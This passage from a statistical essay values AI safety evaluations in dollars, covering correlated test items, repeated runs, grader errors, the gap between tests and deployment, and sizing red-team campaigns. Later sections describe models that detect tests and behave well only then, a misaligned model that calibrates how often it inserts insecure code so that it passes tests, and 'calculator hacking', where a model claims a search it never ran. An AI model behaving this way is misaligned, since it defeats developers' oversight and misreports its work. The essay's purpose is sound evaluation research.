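EVSI(n) = k v n / ((1 + α)(n + αD)).

With D = 1, this is the formula Fleischhacker and colleagues proved for independent items. The design effect multiplies α in only one place. With α = 50 and D = 3.4, results move the estimate as slowly as if the prior were worth 170 items, but the developer's initial uncertainty is still that of a prior worth 50. The ceiling therefore stays at $198,600, and the sample's value approaches it more slowly.

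This formula gives the value of the best linear estimate, which uses only the overall average. A full Bayesian analysis also uses how the failures are spread across families, since ten failures in one family are weaker evidence about the model as a whole than one failure in each of ten families. The formula therefore slightly understates the sample's value to a developer who does the full analysis.

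The best sample size is

n* = √(αD k v / ((1 + α)s)) − αD.

In the running example, with families of 25:

| Correlation | Design effect | n* | EVSI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 655 | $184,600 | $171,500 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 935 | $177,700 | $159,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1,129 | $172,700 | $150,100 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 1,608 | $158,300 | $126,100 |
| 1 | 25 | 2,274 | $128,200 | $82,700 |

As items become more closely related, the developer should buy more of them, even though the whole sample is worth less. But above a design effect of about 50, which would require larger families of related items, the best sample size starts to shrink, and above about 199 the developer should buy nothing.

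A developer that ignores a correlation of 0.1 buys 655 items and expects them to be worth $184,600, but they are worth only $157,700. Buying too few items reduces its net gain by only about $5,500. Overstating the value by about $27,000 could do more damage, for example if the developer is deciding whether to build the test at all.

### More items or more families

Adding items to F existing families cannot raise the sample's value above a fraction F/(F + αρ) of the value of perfect information. For 20 families with a correlation of 0.1, this limit is 80%, the same fraction that 200 independent items provide.

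| Items in 20 families | Equivalent independent items | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | $56,800 |
| 100 | 71 | $116,900 |
| 500 | 147 | $148,200 |
| 2,000 | 183 | $156,100 |
| No limit | 200 | $158,900 |

Going from 500 items to 2,000 costs $30,000 and adds only $7,900 of value. If the 1,500 added items came in 60 new families of 25, they would add about $34,800. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* similarly explains that the number of groups usually matters more than their size in trials that assign whole classes or hospital departments to a treatment.

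If new families cost nothing extra, the developer should put one item in each. Usually someone has to think of a new scenario and write it, which costs c per family on top of the price per item. The best family size is then

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/(sρ)).

With c = $500, s = $20 and ρ = 0.1, the best family size is 15 items. The developer would buy about 37 such families, for a net gain of about $134,000. Families of 25 would do nearly as well, at $132,000, but one item per family would bring only about $81,000. So a moderate number of variations on each scenario is sensible when scenarios are expensive to write.

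### Repeated runs

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a family, and their results are usually strongly correlated. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74.

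Repeating prompts can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. For the median model this factor is 1.34, so no number of repeats would narrow a confidence interval by more than 14%. In the running example, 655 different prompts are worth $184,600. If the developer instead runs 131 prompts five times each and ρ is 0.75, those 655 runs are worth about $152,200.

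Repeating runs makes sense when new prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the same square-root rule as above, with the cost of writing and checking a problem in place of c. They estimate that repetition starts to be worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run. Since runs come in whole numbers, their figures imply that a second run per problem is only worthwhile when a new problem costs about seven times as much as a run.

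Agents can be much less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require tools, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.63 for GPT-5. Even so, they recommend using all the available questions before adding runs. If questions differ five times as much as runs of the same question, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. The paper also gives a simpler formula for confidence intervals, which evaluators should not use with repeated runs because it divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent.

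Refusals of harmful requests may also be less consistent than code. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a small Llama model received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random its responses are. Whether it refused changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. The correlation of 0.74 comes from code at a fairly low temperature, so a developer shouldn't assume it holds for a safety test.

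### Which average the decision depends on

Whether repeats are worth running also depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Once the evaluator has run every question in the benchmark, differences between questions add no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, and only the randomness of individual runs remains.

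The variances that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 show how much this matters. The standard errors below are in percentage points:

| What the evaluator runs | Error for these 99 problems | Error for all such problems |
|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, once each | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 99 problems, five times each | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 495 problems, once each | (a different benchmark) | 2.2 |

Repeated runs more than halve the error for the fixed benchmark but barely reduce it for the wider population of problems. Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent therefore gives the wrong interval for both purposes. Across the models Zhou and colleagues compared, the pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed benchmark. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were statistically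 indistinguishable.

The NIST report applies this distinction to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, splitting the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. An average score can't show this split. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. NIST found that results on the table problems differed more between questions but were more consistent on the same question than results on the fallacies. A repeated run therefore adds less information on the table problems.

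A developer deciding on release should run new prompts rather than repeat old ones, because users won't type the benchmark's prompts and the developer cares about the wider population. Even that population may differ from real use, which is a separate problem. If a contract or regulation sets a threshold on a named benchmark, the developer should run every prompt once before repeating any. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows how the uncertainty from the missing prompts falls when a fixed benchmark is too large to run in full. If the evaluator runs M of N₀ prompts, chosen at random, this part of the variance is 1 − M/N₀ times what it would be if the same number of prompts came from an unlimited population. For 300 of 400 prompts, that is a quarter.

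### Models with several levels

A single correlation can't describe data with several layers, such as runs within prompts, prompts within topics and topics within domains. Hierarchical models include a separate variance for each layer and estimate all the variances together. The estimate for a topic with few items then also uses data from the other topics, which statisticians call partial pooling.

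*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's software package for such models. One example estimates the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding questions, with about 47% correct, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with about 84% correct. The plain average is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, and its standard error is tiny. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. The wide interval is right for a claim about domains in general, since two domains provide very little evidence for one. But the midpoint is right only if coding and reasoning matter equally, so a developer whose users mostly write code should weight the domains by use.

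The usual hierarchical model also assumes that every family has the same correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking this against clustered standard errors, which estimate the variance directly from the family totals. The two methods can disagree if some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't. Clustered standard errors need many families, though, and *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail in small evaluations, where a Bayesian model with clusters is the better choice. With 20 families, a developer should prefer the hierarchical model, even though this means simulating the value of a sample.

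The per-question Dirichlet method of Hariri and colleagues avoids simulation, but it treats the set of questions as fixed. Their formula for the uncertainty of the average therefore describes benchmark accuracy, and adding runs can reduce it to zero. A Dirichlet with concentration α_q for each question implies a correlation of 1/(1 + α_q) between runs, by the copying argument used earlier. If the developer already knows roughly how often the model fails overall, R runs of every prompt provide a fraction

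R/(R + 1/ρ − 1)

of the value of knowing the benchmark score exactly. With a correlation of 0.75, one run per prompt provides 75% and five provide 94%. With a correlation of 0.3, these figures are 30% and 68%, so repeats are worth far more for an inconsistent agent.

The default prior is unsuitable for estimating rare failures. It gives each category a pseudo-count of 1 for every prompt. With the categories safe, borderline and serious, a prompt that the model handles safely in its only run still has an expected serious share of 1/4. After five safe runs, the share is 1/8. Adding prompts doesn't remove this bias because every prompt has it. Hariri and colleagues prove that the default prior leaves the ranking of models unchanged, which is enough for their purpose, but estimating severity requires a better prior.

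They suggest using an earlier model's results as the prior for each question. In their simulations, a few old runs per question improved the ranking of updated models when new runs were scarce, but too many old runs made the ranking worse once new data had accumulated. With a hierarchical model, nobody has to choose the number of old runs by hand, because the model estimates from all the questions together how much they typically differ.

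### Four failures in 328 prompts

A published count can be impossible to interpret if its unit is unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that, on 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If these are treated as four failures in 328 independent prompts, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

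But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted as a failure when any of its five responses was harmful, the four failed prompts could include from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. According to the card, the model's behaviour broke down in about half the responses to one of these prompts, which suggests that harmful responses cluster by prompt.

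For the developer in the running example, the decision would depend on the unit of counting. Under its prior, four serious outcomes in 328 items give an expected rate of 1.19%, so it would hold the model. Four in 1,640 responses give 0.27%, so it would release it. Twenty in 1,640 give 1.21%, so it would hold the model. Both calculations with 1,640 responses wrongly treat them as independent. Publishing the result of every run would cover the three things Kaur recommends reporting: the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation.

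### Why effective sample size misleads for clean runs

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which correctly describes the variance of an average but not necessarily the chance of a clean run. Suppose a model has a 1% rate of serious outcomes and the developer runs 300 items, in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The effective sample size is 88.

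| Assumption | Chance of no serious outcomes |
|---|---|
| 300 independent items | 5% |
| Failure rates of families follow a beta distribution | 23% |
| About 9% of families fail at a rate of 11%, the rest never | 34% |
| 88 independent items | 41% |

Related items make a clean run more likely, because failures cluster in some families and leave others with none. The two middle rows have the same average failure rate and correlation, but the chance of a clean run differs by half. That chance depends on the whole distribution of failure rates across families, which a single effective sample size can't capture.

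In the running example, a clean run must have at least 51 items to justify release if the items are independent. If they come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 and beta-distributed rates, it must have just over 100. Calculating the minimum from the effective sample size would give 171, which is more items than needed here.

Health researchers face the same choice of method when they accept or reject a district's health programme after counting failures in a few villages. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* compares a method that models each cluster's count as beta-binomial with one that only inflates the overall variance by the design effect. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial for clean runs and treats effective sample size as a first approximation. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*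 also warns against relying on design effects for small samples or rare outcomes and suggests simulation instead.

### Estimating the correlation before buying

The developer needs a value for ρ before it buys anything, and an earlier evaluation with the same families is the best source. If p is the overall failure rate and V is the variance of the failure rates across families, the design effect is roughly mV/(p(1 − p)). Subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by m − 1 gives ρ.

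Suppose the previous model had five serious outcomes in 500 items, in 20 families of 25. If all five were in different families, the estimated correlation is about zero. If four were in one family and the fifth in another, it is 0.10, and if all five were in one family, it is 0.17. A single earlier test with so few failures can hardly distinguish these cases. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* (Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where estimates of the correlation often come from small studies with few clusters. It combines knowledge elicited from experts with a Bayesian model of the correlation.

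A developer who estimates ρ from common, borderline outcomes may overstate it for rarer, serious ones. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications in childbirth, rare outcomes mostly had much lower correlations within clusters than common ones. The correlation was 0.231 for severe preeclampsia, which affected 51% of the women, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%.

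For repeated runs, a small pilot is enough to give a rough estimate of the correlation. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. For related items, public data can help. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists item-level safety scores for 81 models on 995 adversarial prompts. A developer could group these prompts by topic or type of attack and see how far failures cluster.

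Uncertainty about the correlation matters less for choosing the sample size than for estimating the sample's value. With families of 25 items and a correlation anywhere between 0 and 0.17, the best sample size in the running example ranges from 655 to about 1,330 items. A developer that buys 1,000 items loses at most about $2,300 of net gain, wherever in that range the correlation falls. If new families are cheap, the developer can avoid the problem by writing one item for each, since the design effect is then 1 whatever the correlation.

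## When the test differs from real use

Writing one item per family makes the items independent, but they still measure only how the model behaves in the test. The developer's decision depends on how the model will behave in real use. Test prompts may be harsher than real ones, a grader may flag harmless responses, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. The deployment gap is the unknown difference between the rates of harm in the test and in real use. A developer that knew the gap could subtract it, so only uncertainty about the gap lowers the value of a test.

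### A ceiling that more items cannot lift

Let μ be the model's average severity in real use, with prior variance τ². Suppose its average severity in the test is μ + δ, where the gap δ has mean zero and variance β² and is unrelated to μ. The average score of n independent items then has variance τ² + β² + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one item's score for a given model. Its covariance with μ is τ². The best linear estimate of μ removes an amount of variance equal to the squared covariance divided by the variance of the average score, so

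EVSI(n) = kτ⁴ / (τ² + β² + σ²/n).

With β = 0, this is the formula Fleischhacker and colleagues proved. More items shrink only the last term. As n grows, EVSI approaches the old ceiling, kτ², multiplied by

f = τ²/(τ² + β²).

In effect, every item in the test belongs to one large family with a shared quirk, and no new item can average it out.

In the running example, τ is 0.141 and σ² is 0.993. The fraction f multiplies the ceiling, the best sample size, its EVSI and its net gain alike:

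| β | f | Ceiling | n* | EVSI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $198,600 | 655 | $184,600 | $171,500 |
| 0.07 (half of τ) | 80% | $158,900 | 524 | $147,600 | $137,200 |
| 0.14 (equal to τ) | 50% | $99,300 | 327 | $92,300 | $85,700 |
| 0.28 (twice τ) | 20% | $39,700 | 131 | $36,900 | $34,300 |

A developer should use fewer test items if they doubt that the test resembles real use, and more if the items are moderately correlated.

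If β equals τ and the developer has bought 327 items, buying more can add at most another $7,000 of value. Halving the gap β would add about $49,300 with the same 327 items. If the developer also adjusts the sample size, its net gain rises by $51,400, which is the most it should pay to halve the gap.

The gap can also make release impossible to justify. The prior mean for the rate of serious outcomes is 1% and the break-even rate is 0.5%, so a clean run has to at least halve the estimate. Under the linear rule, with the gap now measured in the rate of serious outcomes, this takes 51 clean items with no gap and 67 if β is half of τ. If β equals τ, no number of clean items is enough.

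### Prompts unlike real traffic

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

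This comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmark authors choose harmful requests because most users don't send them, and the prompts might resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Textual distance also differs from β, since a model could fail equally often on two very different sets of prompts. But without some assumption linking the test to use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on harm in use, because all the harm could come from prompts outside the test. Choosing a value for β is one way to state that assumption.

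When the developer knows how the test prompts differ from real ones, it can correct for the difference by reweighting. Suppose 90% of test items concern chemistry and 10% medicine, while real traffic has the opposite mix. Weighting the items to match traffic removes the bias, but if scores vary equally in both topics, the estimate from 655 items is only about as precise as one from 81 items drawn from the real mix.

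Medical researchers have a similar problem with observational studies, where treated patients may be older or sicker than untreated ones. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, show how to value such a study in advance. They simulate an ideal randomised trial many times, drawing the true effects from the prior each time. They delete simulated patients until the two groups differ in age, and reweight the remaining patients to correct the imbalance. They then regress each treatment's payoff on the reweighted results to estimate the payoff the decision maker would expect after seeing any given result, and use these estimates to calculate the EVSI from its usual definition.

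The value falls as the imbalance grows. In a simple model, an observational study needs about 180 patients to match a randomised trial of 100. In a chemotherapy model, it needs about 2,250 to match 1,000, and the usual effective-sample-size calculation gives only 1,792. More patients can make up for the imbalance because Benetti and colleagues assume that the study records its cause. In a safety test, any unrecorded difference from real use stays in β, and adding more items does not reduce it.

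A developer can estimate β by comparing past forecasts with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the responses. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. Across several GPT-5-series models, the forecast rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75. The factor was 2.44 when they used older, public conversations instead of recent traffic.

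These factors convert only roughly into β. If the expected severity of 0.13 is off by up to a factor of 1.75 in either direction, the true value lies between 0.07 and 0.23. Setting β to half the width of that range gives 0.08 and a ceiling of about $150,000. The same calculation with a factor of 2.44 gives a β of 0.13 and a ceiling of about $107,000. On these figures, access to recent traffic, which outside auditors usually don't have, could be worth up to $43,000 to the developer in the running example.

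Some forecasts were much further off than the average error suggests. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Improving the replay software would therefore have helped far more than testing extra conversations.

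Their results also support taking the prior seriously. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as predicting that each rate would match the previous model's. It did better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer with good records should therefore value a new test by how well it can detect such changes.

### Grader errors

Suppose a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time. An automated grader flags 90% of harmful responses, which is its sensitivity, and passes 99% of harmless ones, which is its specificity. In 10,000 responses, the expected counts are:

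| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 |

About 92% of the flags are false, and the apparent rate of harm is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when harm is this rare, even a much better grader, which wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless items, would produce about as many false flags as true ones.

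A standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If specificity were 98.9%, a developer who assumed 99% would calculate a rate of 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 38,000 human labels. Until then, uncertainty about the grader acts like β, because grading more items with the same grader does not reduce it.

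At $5 per human review, checking all 109 flags costs $545, compared with $50,000 for reviewing all 10,000 responses. With uncorrected flags, the 10,000 items would be only as informative as about 735 perfectly graded ones, even if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly. Once people have checked the flags, the same items are as informative as about 9,000 perfectly graded ones. Checking the flags costs roughly five cents per item and is probably the best purchase available to a developer looking for rare failures.

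Falsely flagged responses can be borderline rather than harmless. At Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues measure how often users see content that breaks the rules, experts usually find that falsely flagged items are borderline. In the running example, a grader that mislabeled one in three borderline outcomes as serious would raise the expected rate of serious outcomes from 1% to 2%.

Reviewing only the responses a grader flags cannot reveal the harm it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Estimating the true failure rate when there are no flags requires human labels that show how much the judge misses. If those labels put its sensitivity at 20%, bounding the true rate below 0.5% would take about 3,000 items with no flags, instead of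 the 598 needed if the judge missed nothing. A developer can measure sensitivity cheaply by giving the grader responses that people have already confirmed as harmful, but these responses must resemble the failures the developer expects.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that an automated judge can score well on standard measures of agreement with human graders and still produce many false findings of a difference between systems. Combining the judge's scores with a small human-labelled subset corrects the bias and recovers much of the statistical power of full human grading. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, detects some violations mechanically and uses a judge only for the remaining runs.

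### Too little compute per item

A developer can also underestimate a model by stopping its runs too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested agents with different token limits. On a set of narrow hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. Twenty runs with a limit of 2.5 million use as many tokens as one with a limit of 50 million, but would probably miss all of those successes.

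A low limit always biases the result in the same direction, so the developer can add back the shortfall it expects. Only the developer's uncertainty about the shortfall counts towards β. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so this uncertainty can be large for a new model. A correction based on last year's model would probably be too small.

The deployment gap formula makes it possible to compare more items with better ones. Suppose β equals τ with the usual $20 items, and a longer run costing $60 would cut β in half:

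| Item | Best sample | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, β equal to τ | 327 | $6,500 | $85,700 |
| $60, β half of τ | 285 | $17,100 | $122,300 |

The longer runs are clearly better, and would remain so at any price up to $280 per item.

In practice, longer runs may cost less than this. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. But each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further percentage point costs more than the last. On some tasks, extra compute hardly helps. Every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, stopped improving within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that a larger budget helped agents on offensive hacking tasks but brought no meaningful improvement on defensive ones.

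Before choosing a limit, a developer can run a few items with a much higher one to see where the results stop improving. AISI is working on a similar idea, "minimum informative budgets", and on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

### Models that behave differently in tests

The deployment gap formula assumes that the gap is unrelated to the model's real behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the gap grows as its behaviour in real use gets worse. In the extreme case, test results look the same whatever the model does after release. Their covariance with real behaviour is then zero, and so is EVSI, however many items the test has.

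Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse this problem with game theory. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times, and releases it only if it finds no deliberately insecure code. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the company doesn't want. What a clean result is worth depends on how a misaligned model would behave:

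- If it inserts flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.
- If it recognises every test, it passes them all and the odds stay even.
- If it cannot tell tests from real use and gains only from inserting flaws, its best strategy is to insert one in about every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and would insert about ten flaws after release.

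In the last case, more tests would reduce the number of flaws after release, but the chance of passing would stay at about 37%, because the model's best strategy becomes more cautious as the number of tests grows. More tests can also achieve nothing if real use often contains unmistakable signs that tests lack. A misaligned model can then comply whenever it sees no such sign, so it passes any number of tests and misbehaves only when it is certain that it is in use. A model can behave in these ways without desires or real understanding. Kovařík and colleagues compare such a model to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

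Even a small chance of such behaviour changes how the developer in the running example should read a clean run. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model recognises the test and never fails in it, while its real rate of serious outcomes still follows the original prior:

| Clean items | Chance that the model recognised the test | Expected rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 0.44% |
| 400 | 25% | 0.33% |
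| 1,000 | 34% | 0.37% |
| 5,000 | 53% | 0.53% |

Clean items lower the expected rate at first, but a very long run of them starts to raise it. Few ordinary models could produce such a run, so it makes it more likely that the model recognised the test. After about 3,700 clean items, the expected rate rises above the break-even rate of 0.5%, and the developer should hold the model again. If the model could not recognise the test, the expected rate after 5,000 clean items would be 0.01%.

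Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts. Given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each company's closed family did best. Because the models were asked, these figures don't show whether they consider the question during a test or act on the answer. The difference between tests and real traffic can also be much more obvious. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled conversations from their simulated deployment as tests at rates close to those for real traffic, which is another reason to build tests from real conversations.

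Reading a model's responses is not a reliable way to check whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated tests from real chats in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign that it had recognised a test. With another model, test recognition was so evident that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment.

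There is less agreement about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that telling models they are being evaluated greatly reduces a measured bias in almost all of them. Studies summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) find that the effect varies in size and even direction between models, and that some open models show hardly any. A developer can run part of its own test with and without a note telling the model it is being evaluated. If the note changes the results, the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, and it probably wasn't already treating every item as a test. If the results stay the same, either the model behaves no differently when it thinks it is being tested, or it had already recognised the test without the note.

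### Contaminated items and later changes

Developers train models on much of the internet, which includes many published benchmarks. A model may therefore have learned a safe response to a particular test item without becoming safer in general. Suppose this has happened with 40% of the 655 items in the running example, and the model always handles those items safely. If the developer knows which items they are and drops them, the remaining 393 are worth about $176,200. If the developer doesn't notice and counts every item as new, it will underestimate severity, and the test is worth only about $128,500. Identifying the contaminated items is worth about $48,000, far more than the $5,240 it would cost to replace all 262 of them at $20 each.

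A model can still recognise private items as tests, even though keeping them private prevents it from memorising them. Williams and colleagues found that private evaluations were as easy to detect as public ones, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

The model can also change after the test if its developer updates its instructions, gives it new tools or retrains it. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because of such updates. If these changes are unrelated to the original rate, the test keeps the value it had for the original version but provides no information about the changes. If the changes add a standard deviation of 0.1 to average severity and k is $10 million, they create $100,000 of expected loss that no test before release could have removed. A second test of about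 620 items, costing $12,400, would remove roughly that much expected loss if it has no deployment gap of its own.

A repeated test has the same weakness as the original if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument." After release, the developer can avoid much of this problem by grading a random sample of real conversations, which contain no test for the model to recognise.

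## Sizing red teaming, where attempts adapt and failures are repaired

A random sample of ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, so developers also pay red teams to attack their models. If a role-play prompt gets a partly harmful answer on the fortieth attempt, the red teamer will probably spend the next twenty attempts refining it. The attempts are therefore not exchangeable, so the earlier formulas don't apply.

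Published success rates can hide this. Many count a harmful goal as achieved if any of several attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that if attempts were independent and each worked 1% of the time, 90 attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Adaptive attempts don't follow this formula, because the chance of success changes as the attacker learns. Grader errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 90 attempts on a perfectly safe model have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false success.

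### One campaign, one trial

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur argues that a whole campaign should count as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

The strength of a campaign's evidence depends on how often it would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Kaur measures this in bits, where one bit halves the odds, so the result provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. A benchmark that elicits harm at a rate of 0.1% from unsafe models and 0.05% from acceptable ones would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses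 to provide the same evidence. At $20 per prompt, that would cost $88,000.

Now suppose the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but also succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing then gives only 0.58 bits. Five such campaigns give 2.92 bits if all five find nothing, but the chance of that against an acceptable model is 0.15⁵, or about one in 13,000.

To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. *AuditBench* (2026) discusses exercises in which teams search for behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. With a uniform prior, this gives an expected success rate of 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to 95%. The planted behaviour also has to be hard to find, because any red team would do well against a model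 that reveals it when asked.

The control should use the same kind of team and the same limits as the real campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what red teaming finds. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, since someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. If the developer only has an upper bound on this rate, Kaur recommends using that bound, which understates what a clean campaign proves.

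### What a campaign is worth

Suppose a model brings the usual $500,000 of benefit over 100,000 uses, and a rare attack does $1 million of harm each time it succeeds. Over those uses, an unsafe model would average one such attack and an acceptable model 0.1. Releasing the unsafe model loses $500,000 on average, and releasing the acceptable one gains $400,000. If the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, the developer would hold it, and perfect information is worth $200,000.

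Ordinary items don't help at such low rates of harm, because the developer would need about 24,800 clean ones, costing $496,000, before release became the better choice.

A campaign with success rates of 90% and 10% finds nothing half the time. The developer then releases the model, so the EVSI of one campaign is

0.5 × 0.9 × $400,000 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $155,000.

For prices, TrustedSec, a security company, puts a conventional red-team assessment of a mid-size company at $40,000 to $80,000. Aona, which sells AI security services, gives AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 for an AI red-teaming engagement of two to four weeks. The lower end of that range is roughly US$10,000. These are sellers' own figures, but they are good enough for an example:

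| Independent campaigns | EVSI | Net gain at $40,000 each | Net gain at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $155,000 | $115,000 | $145,000 |
| 2 | $159,500 | $79,500 | $139,500 |
| 3 | $187,400 | $67,400 | $157,400 |
| 5 | $196,100 | −$3,900 | $146,100 |

At $40,000 per campaign the developer should buy one, and at $10,000 it should buy three. The second campaign adds only $4,500 in value, because if only one of the two succeeds, the odds are even again and the developer holds, whereas a third campaign would break the tie.

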